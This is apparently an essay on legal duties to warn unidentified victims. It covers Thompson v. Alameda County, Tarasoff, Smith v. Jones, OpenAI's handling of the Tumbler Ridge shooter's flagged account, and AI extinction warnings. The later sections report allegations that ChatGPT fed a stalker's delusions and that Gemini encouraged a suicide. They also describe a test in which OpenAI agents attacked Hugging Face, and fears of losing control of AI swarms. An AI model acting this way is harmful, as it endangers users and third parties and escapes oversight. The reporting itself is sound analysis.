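Tobriner's best example is a doctor whose patient is taking a drug that makes it dangerous to drive. The court had said in its 1976 opinion that the doctor must warn the patient, partly to protect other people. Nobody knows which pedestrian the patient might hit. Tobriner thought it would be absurd to limit the doctor's duty to pedestrians who could be identified in advance, and most people would surely agree. The doctor doesn't need to find the victim, because the patient can prevent the accident by not driving.

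Another example came from a federal case that the court had relied on in 1976. The Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, sent a patient to work on a farm without telling the farmer that the patient had threatened to kill his own wife. The farmer let him come and go outside working hours, and he borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her. As Tobriner described the decision, the federal court held the agency liable for failing to tell the farmer that the patient needed close supervision. So even when the potential victim is identified, as the wife was, the duty to protect her may require a warning to somebody else.

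The obvious person to tell was James's mother. She could have watched him closely, kept track of where he went and made sure he was never alone with small children. Tobriner argued that, as his legal custodian, she would have had a duty to do so once she knew of the threat. The majority's worries about notifying hundreds of families did not apply to telling her, and the county had to speak to her anyway because it was sending him to live in her house.

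In reply to Tobriner, the majority doubted that a mother would tell the neighbours that her son was dangerous. That may be true, but it does not address what Tobriner wanted her to do. The majority also called the idea that she might have prevented the killing "attenuated conjecture", since she would have had to watch a nearly 18-year-old minute by minute, which would have defeated the purpose of his leave. It added that she knew he had been locked up for 18 months and that, unlike the foster mother in 1968, she was not in danger herself.

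The last of these answers is the weakest, because the doctor's patient and the farmer were not the people in danger either. The doubt about supervision is more serious, since no parent can watch a teenager every minute and James might have slipped out. But knowing that your son has been in custody is very different from knowing that he plans to kill a child nearby. The killing also took place at James's mother's house within a day of his arrival, so it is at least plausible that a warning would have helped. Tobriner thought a jury should decide whether the county had been careless and whether its silence had caused Jonathan's death, but the majority ended the case before anyone could hear evidence on either point.

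Tobriner also accused the majority of giving the county a protection that the legislature had chosen not to give it. The legislature had shielded the decision to release an offender, but not carelessness in carrying it out. In the twelve years since the 1968 ruling, Tobriner had heard no complaint that it was endangering parole or probation. He conceded in a footnote that constant public warnings might turn voters against these programmes, but pointed out that this had little to do with informing the person taking James in.

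The later history of the therapists' duty helps explain the disagreement. A duty that can be fulfilled only by warning the victim makes little sense when nobody can find the victim, but a duty to protect avoids this problem because it can be fulfilled in other ways. Californians kept confusing the two duties. A state law that took effect in 1986 limited therapists' liability to serious threats against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims", which wrote the condition Tobriner had rejected into statute for therapists. Weinstock and colleagues recount that unclear wording in that law then led courts in 2004 to treat warning as the only acceptable response.

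In one of those cases, a patient's father told the therapist, David Goldstein, that the patient was thinking of harming his former girlfriend's new partner, Keith Ewing. At Goldstein's urging, the father took the patient to a hospital, which admitted him. The hospital later discharged him over Goldstein's objections, and the next day the patient killed Ewing and then himself. An appeal court held that Goldstein could be liable because he hadn't warned Ewing or the police, although he had tried hard to protect Ewing by having the patient hospitalized. In 2006 the legislature amended the law so that a warning would be enough to fulfil the duty but not the only way to do so.

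### When a group counts as identifiable

Canadian courts faced a similar threat in a case usually called *Smith v. Jones*, after the pseudonyms of a psychiatrist and the man he had examined. Police had arrested Jones in 1996 for an attack on a sex worker in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. His lawyer sent him to Dr Smith for an assessment and assured him that nothing he said could be disclosed without his consent. Renke's *Secrets and Lives* reports that, in a ninety-minute interview, Jones said he had planned to kill the woman and had prepared his basement for it. He said he also planned to kill other sex workers, and that the first killing was to be a "trial run" to see whether he could live with it.

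Smith told the lawyer the next day that Jones was likely to act on these fantasies unless he received treatment. Months later, Smith learned that the judge about to sentence Jones would not be told any of this, and went to court for permission to disclose it. The trial judge ruled that Smith must tell the police and prosecutors. An appeal court allowed Smith to disclose the information but did not require it, because the rule under which Smith had applied didn't let a court impose duties. The appeal court did not rule out the existence of such a duty.

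In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Jones v. Smith* (1999), six of nine judges upheld the permission. They wrote that a court may set aside lawyer-client secrecy when "an identifiable person or group" faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Judges must consider how clear, serious and imminent the danger is, and may weigh these factors differently in different cases. The majority held that sex workers in the Downtown Eastside were a clearly identified group. The three dissenters agreed that Smith should be able to warn the authorities, but would have let him disclose only his professional opinion, not Jones's confession.

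It is hard to see why these women formed an identifiable group if the young children around one house in Piedmont did not. The children were probably fewer and easier to find. Richardson's rule also allowed for a group of victims, so the two courts differed more in how they applied their rules than in how they worded them. Renke complains that the Canadian judges offered little practical guidance, and they did leave it unclear how large or loosely defined a group can be.

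The cases differ in other ways. Jonathan's parents wanted damages from a county that had kept silent, whereas Smith wanted permission to speak, and a court can allow a warning without punishing people who fail to give one. Smith also didn't have to find and warn hundreds of women. The information could go to the police and prosecutors, who could act on it while Jones awaited sentencing. This fits Tobriner's argument well, since the women could be protected by dealing with the man who threatened them, without anyone knowing which of them he would attack.

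### Telling some passengers and not others

On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The US embassy in Moscow posted a notice about the call for its staff, but the public heard nothing. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Investigators later judged the call a hoax and its timing a coincidence. The victims' families still wanted to know why some travellers had been able to take the threat into account when others had not.

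Congress passed new rules in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, officials may notify selected travellers of a threat only if it applies to them alone. Officials could privately warn a diplomat about a threat to shoot her at the airport, but not about a bomb that would kill everybody on the plane.

The law doesn't require officials to announce every threat. They decide case by case, considering how specific and credible the threat is, whether they can counter it, whether an announcement would expose secret sources, and whether passengers could do anything to protect themselves. Some of these considerations resemble Richardson's, but specificity is only one factor, not a prerequisite for a duty. If officials conclude that they can't adequately protect a flight, they must cancel it. Here the rules follow Tobriner's reasoning, because if the government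 decides not to warn passengers, it must still protect them in some other way.

Under the ban on private warnings, officials who decide against a public announcement may have to let a colleague board a plane that they would never board themselves. Preventing one death seems better than preventing none, and the colleague's death wouldn't help the other passengers. But a private warning may not reduce the number of deaths, because the airline can sell the empty seat to someone who hasn't heard. The best justification for the ban is probably that it gives officials a strong reason to take a threat seriously, since they can't quietly protect their own people first. This applies to any organisation whose staff learn of a danger before the public does.

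### Which reasons concern the victim?

If an unnamed child had a weaker claim to protection, there should be some reason not to warn even when a warning would be easy and effective. One way to look for such a reason is to ask whether each of the majority's arguments would also apply to a known victim, and whether it would excuse the county for not warning James's mother.

| Reason for not warning | If the victim is known | If only the mother is told |
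|---|---|---|
| Many warnings dilute one another | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| People already take precautions | Weaker, because the threat is specific | Weaker, because she can watch him |
| Warnings take staff time | Hardly applies | Hardly applies |
| Warnings stigmatise the offender | Weaker, because few people hear | Weaker, because few people hear |
| Predictions are often wrong | Applies equally | Applies equally |
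| The public must accept the risks of release | The majority did not apply it | The majority applied it |

Dilution, existing precautions and staff time concern only whether a warning would work and how much effort it would take. They have no bearing on how much Jonathan's life mattered, and the majority accepted that the county owed reasonable care to all its citizens. Stigma is a moral consideration, but on the offender's behalf. It would count against a warning in the same way whether or not the offender had named a child, although warning a whole neighbourhood makes the harm greater.

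The majority also wrote that the legislature had chosen to continue probation and parole because they benefit society, and that the public must bear the risk that some offenders will commit new crimes. Yet they would have allowed a claim by someone whom James had named, so on their view only a statistical victim has to bear that risk without a warning. Their argument for accepting the risk resembles Frick's argument for the risky vaccine, since everyone gains something from a system that rehabilitates offenders and each person's risk from it is normally small.

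This is a reasonable defence of the release programme, but a much weaker defence of silence about James. Once the county knew of his threat, the risk was concentrated on a small number of children living near one house rather than spread evenly across the people of California. Under Frick's Decomposition Test, the county would then have had to justify its conduct to those children, and the general benefits of probation would not have been enough if a short conversation could have reduced their risk. Accepting that a system carries some danger also doesn't mean agreeing not to be told about a particular danger when it arises.

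The majority also tried to distinguish Jonathan from Tarasoff by saying that the county had no relationship with him. But the therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff either. Their duty came from their relationship with Poddar, and the county had, if anything, more control over James than a therapist has over an outpatient.

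## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Alameda County knew that James had threatened to kill a child near his mother's home. OpenAI may have known much less in June 2025, when it closed a user's ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence and didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits. One question in these cases is whether a company can owe a warning when nobody knows who is in danger.

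### From the flagged account to the attack

OpenAI accepted the outline of these events in a letter from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, sixteen days after the shooting. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The company then referred that account to the police.

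The plaintiffs claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. No court has tested this claim yet, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because more senior staff may have overruled the two employees. If the claim is true, the company decided against a warning that people who had read the messages wanted to give, rather than simply overlooking the danger.

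The public also doesn't know what the messages said. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) describes a teenager who had "played out violent scenarios" on ChatGPT, whereas the Government of British Columbia (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats". Unlike a threat, a violent scenario doesn't necessarily announce an intention, since the person writing it may be working on a novel. It's hard to judge OpenAI's decision fairly without knowing which description is more accurate.

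### Did the missing target matter?

After the shooting, OpenAI said that it reports a conversation to the police when its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. As worded, this rule does not require a known victim, since "others" could be anybody.

OpenAI seems to have given some weight to whether a user named a target. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing in a conversation. So a user's silence on these points probably counted against a referral before the change. O'Leary added that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. A user therefore no longer has to state a target, though the risk must still be credible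 and imminent.

The letter doesn't distinguish between the lack of a known target and the lack of a known time, and timing may have mattered more. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who thought in June that no attack was imminent may have been right. The Logic reported that Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, criticised how the company assessed the credibility and imminence of threats. Neither credibility nor imminence depends on knowing who the victim would be.

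Waiting until a danger is imminent makes more sense for a therapist, who will probably see the patient again next week, than for a company that has just banned the user. When OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account, it gave up its easiest way of noticing that she was getting worse, and it then failed to connect her with her second account. A ban also does very little to protect potential victims, because someone can be just as dangerous without a ChatGPT account.

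The police wouldn't have needed a victim's name either, because they would have gone to see Van Rootselaar, just as Tobriner wanted the county to speak to James's mother. Unlike the psychiatrist in *Smith v. Jones*, OpenAI didn't need a judge's permission, since its own policy already provided for referrals. It's unclear whether a visit would have prevented the shooting. Eight months was enough time to arrange treatment or remove weapons, but a worried officer might also have found nothing and closed the file.

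It's unclear when OpenAI changed its criteria. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", and Global News asked for the exact date but got no answer. If the new criteria were in place before 10 February, OpenAI could have reviewed its old bans and reported this one in time. In March, Solomon asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a similar review. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that the minister wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

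Altman later apologised for the company not alerting the authorities when it banned the first account. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The apology doesn't settle what OpenAI owed anyone in June 2025, because people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it.

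### The lawsuits

According to Narcity's *Lawsuits depict details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs in the first seven suits included Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker shot in the head, and parents of children who died. Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits, saying it had walked away from mediation. British Columbia then filed its own suit in California, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. The province wants the company to pay for a new school. Its attorney general has cited calls by AI leaders for a slowdown.

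Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, has made the most direct argument for a duty to warn. In a 29 October filing, he compared OpenAI to the therapists in *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied on 18 November that it had no duty to alert the police, and that neither ChatGPT nor the defendants are licensed psychotherapists under California law.

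OpenAI is right about the licence, but that may not be enough to rule out a duty to warn. The duty in *Tarasoff* rested on a special relationship with the dangerous person, so the question is whether providing a chatbot can create one. Infobae reports OpenAI figures showing that Van Rootselaar averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025, far more contact than a therapist has with a patient. But a therapist listens to the patient, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads most conversations. The plaintiffs' case seems stronger from the point when employees read Van Rootselaar's conversations and had to decide what to do.

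The comparison with therapists could also hurt Stacey's case. California law limits a therapist's liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims, so OpenAI could accept the comparison and still argue that nobody could have identified the people who died. According to Infobae, OpenAI has already told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This resembles the county's defence in *Thompson*.

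That figure has limits as evidence. The province and the school district say the record OpenAI wants to keep sealed contains more than 29,000 messages. The larger number may include ChatGPT's replies, or the two sides may be counting different accounts. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement covers only about a third of the record. A user can also threaten classmates, teachers or a whole town without mentioning a school. Such a group might still be identifiable, since the Supreme Court of Canada was willing to treat sex workers in one district of Vancouver as an identifiable group.

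OpenAI also pointed out that use fell to about three messages a day from November 2025. The drop might help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT had little to do with the attack, but it can't justify a decision the company made in June.

OpenAI also argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same free-speech protection under the First Amendment of the US Constitution as books and video games, and that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product. These seem better answers to the claim that ChatGPT was unsafe by design than to the claim that somebody should have called the police, because that claim is about what employees did with information they already had.

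The case may not stay in California. OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and in September it also asked for the trial to be held in British Columbia. The families answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs. The province argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and the records of OpenAI's internal review, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

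Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley was due to hear the motion on 17 December 2026, along with a request from the publisher of The Wall Street Journal to unseal the records. News reports up to 20 November mention no ruling on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

### A user who named his targets

If OpenAI stayed silent about Van Rootselaar because there was no identified target, one would expect it to give a warning when a user does name someone. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint Edelson PC filed in a San Francisco court on 9 April, a woman using the name Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI gave no warning in such a case.

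Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. She says ChatGPT encouraged these delusions and wrote dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, then rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe alleges that an employee had reviewed the account, which contained chat logs naming people he was stalking, and that OpenAI warned none of them.

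In November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself, identified the user and asked for a permanent ban. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. The user then threatened her in voicemails and texts. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was unfit to stand trial, but in April a court ordered his release because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

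Doe hasn't seen the chat logs and relies on documents and emails he sent her and on his descriptions of his conversations. The date of one of her best details is also in doubt. She says the account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" when the employee reviewed it in August, but she learned of the title from a screenshot he sent in late September. Elsewhere her lawyers cite it as evidence that he became more dangerous after OpenAI restored the account. She has better evidence that OpenAI had her name. She says that within days of the restoration he emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave her full name, and copied her on the email.

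| | Tumbler Ridge | Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the flag | Conversations about gun violence | "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity |
| OpenAI's response | Closed the account | Closed it, then restored it the next day |
| Target in the chats | None publicly known | Several people, Doe alleges |
| Reviewers' opinion | Two saw a credible threat, the plaintiffs allege | One thought the deactivation was a mistake, Doe alleges |
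| Warnings | None before the attack | None, Doe alleges |

If the allegations in both cases are true, a named target wasn't enough to make OpenAI warn anyone. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes a similar suit against Google, in which Jonathan Gavalas's father alleges that the company's chatbot, Gemini, encouraged his son to kill himself. Google's systems had reportedly flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. The person in danger was the user, so the victim was easy to identify.

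But these cases can't show that identification makes no difference, because people sue when a company stayed silent and something went wrong. Suppose OpenAI reported 90 of every 100 dangerous users who named a target and only 10 of every 100 who didn't. Identification would then matter a lot, yet the ten unreported users who had named someone could still lead to lawsuits like Doe's. To tell whether identification makes a difference, we would need to know how many accounts of each kind OpenAI reviewed and how many it reported.

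Doe's case also differs in ways unrelated to whether a victim was named. If the employee thought the user was harmless, the question of whom to warn never came up. By the time Doe wrote to OpenAI, she knew more about the danger than the company did. She mainly needed OpenAI to cut off the user's access, although other people on his alleged list might have needed a warning. O'Leary's letter is therefore better evidence about the role of identification than the comparison between the two cases. It suggests that the lack of an identified target counted against a referral in 2025, but not that it was decisive.

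### Should the law require a call to the police?

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a narrow duty to protect or warn people. The duty would apply when a company's automated systems flag a conversation as dangerous, and might require the company to restrict the account, alert the authorities or call an emergency contact. Lior considers the OpenAI case fairly straightforward because software had flagged the messages and people had reviewed them. Twenty-nine US states already require therapists to warn or protect, and another seventeen permit them to.

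Such a duty would also avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product. The court would ask the ordinary negligence question of whether the company acted with reasonable care once it saw the warning signs.

Lior's most surprising argument is that the duty could be easier to justify for chatbots than for therapists. A therapist who warns someone has to break a professional promise of confidentiality, while AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality. That is a reasonable description of the law, but many users tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer. Legislators might well respond by giving those conversations stronger protection, which would somewhat weaken Lior's argument.

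The law professor Michael Geist prefers more transparency to more police reports. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a column first written for The Globe and Mail, Geist (2026) warns that a low threshold for reporting could expose users to police investigations "or worse". The same standard would presumably spread to emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write. Geist wants companies to publish their rules for escalating a case and the number of reports they make each year. If the rules prove too strict, governments could then set uniform ones.

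Those yearly numbers would be useful, particularly if they separated users who had named a target from those who had not. But publishing a bad rule doesn't protect anyone until somebody changes it. Geist also thinks we should judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them, which makes the claim about the two reviewers important. If they believed the case met the threshold, the company may have misapplied its own rule. If they thought it should report the account even though the case fell short, the rule was probably too strict.

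False alarms are a more serious problem here than they were for Alameda County. Lior expects many of them, partly because violent talk is common online. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. If software flags all 100 but also one in a thousand harmless users, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms. Sending all of these to the police would be absurd. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the flagged harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, they will report about 1,100 people, one in eleven of whom will be planning an attack.

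These figures are invented, and real reviewers would certainly miss some attackers. But they show that the objection applies much more strongly to automatic reports than to reports that follow a careful human review. Ten unnecessary visits for each planned attack seems acceptable if an officer asks some polite questions and leaves, but less so if armed police break down the door, or if the user lives under a government that would like to read people's conversations for other reasons. As Lior points out, the reviewers' skill is also doubtful, since even trained therapists find it hard to predict violence.

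Companies could also respond to a duty to warn by monitoring less. If they are liable only for dangers they know about, a company that never looks at its users' conversations has nothing to report, much like a ministry that closes its testing centres. Lior thinks courts would reject such wilful blindness, and they might, given how much public evidence there now is that chatbots can contribute to serious harm. But a court can hardly blame a company for not looking unless it had a duty to look, and imposing that duty would bring about the corporate surveillance that worries Geist.

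One compromise would require a report only when trained reviewers have read the messages and concluded that the user is a credible danger to others. This would have covered Van Rootselaar if the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, and it wouldn't oblige a company to read more than it already does. Companies would have some incentive to avoid reviewing messages, but they also have their own reasons to look for dangerous users, since none wants its product linked to a massacre.

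Lior also notes that it may be unclear to whom a company owes the duty when a user hasn't chosen a victim. This makes it hard for a judge in a suit for damages to decide which bereaved or injured people can sue. A legislature could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring companies to report credible threats to the police and fining those that don't, even if nobody ever found out who the victim would have been.

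## Warnings that AI could kill everyone

The Tumbler Ridge families have to explain how OpenAI could owe a warning when nobody could have said whom the attacker would shoot. Human extinction doesn't raise that difficulty, because everyone alive would be a victim. But not all public warnings about AI are about extinction, and the argument changes if some people would survive.

### Whom the warnings describe

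In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. "Extinction" means that everyone would die, but the statement doesn't explain how AI would kill them. The comparisons don't help much either, since a pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that it can be difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that the statement was kept short in an attempt to overcome this.

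More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace development deliberately. The letter mentions no deaths, so readers must infer what an uncontrolled system might do and to whom. Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

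This vagueness probably helped the letter attract signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz said he would have preferred more explicit language about the threat to human existence, but that leaving it out let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. A letter that described everyone's death would have made the victims clearer, but perhaps far fewer people would have signed it.

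Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had signed both earlier warnings. He lists risks including losing control of AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. His main example is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei accepts that "no one was hurt", but worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

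The particular people in the essay's opening are two patients, Amodei and his father. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He mentions these cases to explain why he wants AI to advance medicine. He thus ties the benefits of AI to identified people, but describes the dangers in terms of systems, attacks and money. Other writers about AI may well do the same, because they can name people who are already ill but not the victims of a future catastrophe.

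### Knowing who is at risk, but not whether they will die

Extinction is a common risk, like pattern D in the town of 1,000 people, where either everyone dies or nobody does. We know whom the disaster would kill, even though we don't know whether it will happen. The small exceptions are people who will die of other causes first and victims who are not yet born. Every other living person is identified, because being identified means being a particular person in danger.

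This changes the dispute between Frick and his critics. In pattern B, exactly one of the town's residents will die and nobody knows who. If a certain death counts as a claim of 1, each resident has an ex ante claim of 0.001. The ex post claim is 1, because somebody will certainly die. It matters a lot which measure is right, since they differ by a factor of a thousand.

In pattern D each resident again has a 1 in 1,000 risk, so the ex ante claim is still 0.001. The ex post claim is the full harm to a victim, which is 1, multiplied by the 1 in 1,000 chance that there will be any victims. This is also 0.001, so it makes no difference here which claim we use.

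More generally, suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would kill a random share *f* of the people exposed. Each person's ex ante claim is *p* × *f*, while the ex post claim is simply *p*. The ex post claim is therefore 1/*f* times as strong, and the gap closes as the share of people who would die approaches 100%. The 1% probabilities in this table are only illustrations:

| Danger | Chance of disaster | Share who would die | Ex ante claim | Ex post claim |
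|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, pattern B | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 |
| Town, pattern D | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Human extinction | 1% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

It matters whether a warning is about extinction, because the victims of a smaller disaster may not be known in advance. If terrorists used AI to make a virus that killed a tenth of humanity, nobody could say beforehand which tenth, so the dispute over unknown victims would still apply. It would also apply to many of the cyberattacks that worry Amodei, if they killed anyone.

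An ex post contractualist could refuse to discount the claim, but then a one in a billion chance of a fatal accident would have the same weight as a certain death. Steuwer's distinction between doomed and luckless victims doesn't reopen the dispute either. Everyone may already be doomed because the methods for controlling advanced AI contain a fatal flaw, but since nobody knows whether they do, we still have to multiply the claim's weight by the chance that the flaw exists.

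So someone who thinks unknown victims have weaker claims can't discount a warning of extinction for that reason. But each person's claim is still weak, because the disaster probably won't happen.

### A trapped miner against everyone else

Suppose a miner will die underground unless somebody pays for a rescue, and the same money could instead remove a 1% risk of human extinction. Removing that risk would raise each of the other eight billion people's chance of survival by 1 percentage point. A rescue would raise the miner's by 99 points, not 100, because the miner would still face the risk of extinction. If the strength of a claim is proportional to that gain, the miner's claim is 99 times as strong as anyone else's. A contractualist who compares claims one at a time must therefore save the miner, however many others are at risk, because adding people doesn't strengthen anyone's claim.

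The expected deaths are 80 million on one side and about one on the other. Utilitarians aren't the only people who find it absurd to save the miner instead. Frick already thought the ex ante view "goes too far" when it favoured rescuing one miner at the cost of about twenty later deaths, and here the expected loss is four million times as large.

The verdict also depends strangely on timing. Suppose the accident hasn't happened yet and could trap anyone on earth. Each person then has a one in eight billion chance of being the miner and a 1% chance of dying in the extinction, which is 80 million times as likely. Everyone would want the money spent on preventing extinction, including the person who later ends up underground. Frick's Decomposition Test doesn't let the authorities rely on that preference once the miner is trapped. The test is convincing when it stops researchers from killing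 people to find a cure, but less so here, because nobody is proposing to kill the miner and saving him would leave everyone in danger.

One could instead add up serious harms but not trivial ones. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) extends this approach to small risks. We then have to decide whether a 1% risk of death is a trivial harm or a serious harm that may not happen. The second answer seems right for extinction because, although a billion headaches never amount to a death, eight billion people who share a 1% risk could all die.

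Another reply is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which matters enormously to longtermists, who think we have a compelling moral reason to improve the prospects of people in the very far future. But this reply doesn't help if we judge claims one at a time. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically give future people only "extremely weak claims", whether we measure them ex ante or ex post. This may be because any particular person who might live five thousand years from now is very unlikely to exist whatever we do, and nothing we do today is likely to change that person's prospects by much. The living have much stronger claims, since a 1% risk of death is large for anyone.

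A call to slow AI down could put real people in a position like the miner's. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, some people who are ill today might live if AI advances quickly and die if it doesn't. His own father died shortly before a cure was found. If a slowdown lowered one patient's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, that patient's claim against it would be 0.05, five times as strong as anyone's claim to be free of a 1% risk of extinction. Comparing claims one at a time would therefore rule out the slowdown, even if it removed the whole risk and only one such patient existed. Amodei still favours slowing down, arguing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

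### What a single warning is worth

A warning rarely eliminates a risk, so a person's claim to be warned depends on how much the warning would reduce it. Suppose an engineer at an AI company could reduce the 1% risk of extinction by a millionth of its size by speaking out. For someone with fifty years left to live, that would add about 16 seconds of expected life. No individual could reasonably ask the engineer to give up a career for that. But across eight billion people, the same reduction would save 80 lives in expectation, and most of us would expect an engineer to risk a career to save that many.

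This is the argument used to excuse the technician with the dangerous product, on a much larger scale. It depends on refusing to add up many small benefits, not on the victims being unknown, and it becomes less attractive as the number of people grows.

The engineer's sacrifice could also be much smaller. A company can easily dismiss one employee who speaks to a newspaper, but it would struggle to dismiss hundreds who sign the same letter, particularly when its own chief executive or chief scientist has signed too. The employees' letter therefore made giving a warning less risky for each of them, though they had to agree on milder words.

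People may have a claim to know about the danger even if knowing doesn't make anyone safer. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the center had released the 2023 statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*. Unlike the drug company's customers with kidney disease, the people who hear this warning have no special knowledge of their own risk. But they can vote, protest or refuse to work on the technology, and they have a reasonable claim to help decide whether the benefits are worth the risk. Amodei agrees that society "must have a say in how this technology is used".

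Employees of AI companies differ from most people who could warn others, because they share the danger. Officials who hear about a bomb on a plane can quietly take another flight, but nobody could escape human extinction. Employees therefore have a selfish reason to speak up, although their pay may also give them a reason to stay silent.

### Sharing a risk equally or avoiding a catastrophe

Everyone bears a common risk equally, so if we care about fairness, we might prefer it to a danger that falls on a few people. Ralph Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) proves that this preference conflicts with the wish to avoid catastrophes.

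The conflict arises even with two people, Maria and Tom. Consider two cases in which the expected number of deaths is one. In the first, Maria will certainly die and Tom will live. In the second, each faces an independent 50% risk, so there is a 25% chance that neither dies, a 50% chance that one does and a 25% chance that both do. Someone who wants risks shared equally will prefer the second case.

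Suppose, as Keeney did, that we judge each situation only by how many people die. Let zero deaths have a badness of 0, one death a badness of 1, and two deaths a badness of *b*. Maria's certain death then scores 1. The separate risks carry a one-half chance of one death and a one-quarter chance of two, so they score 0.5 + *b*/4. This is less than 1 only if *b* is less than 2, so anyone who prefers to share the risk must think that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. But someone who is averse to catastrophes thinks they are more than twice as bad, so nobody can consistently hold both views.

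In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) also used a two-person society with four possible outcomes: neither dies, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. Patterns A to D correspond to four ways of spreading one expected death over these outcomes. The last two columns show how bad each is if *b* is 1.6, which someone who wants to share risks might choose, or 3, which someone averse to catastrophes might choose.

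| Pattern | Neither dies | One dies | Both die | Badness if *b* = 1.6 | Badness if *b* = 3 |
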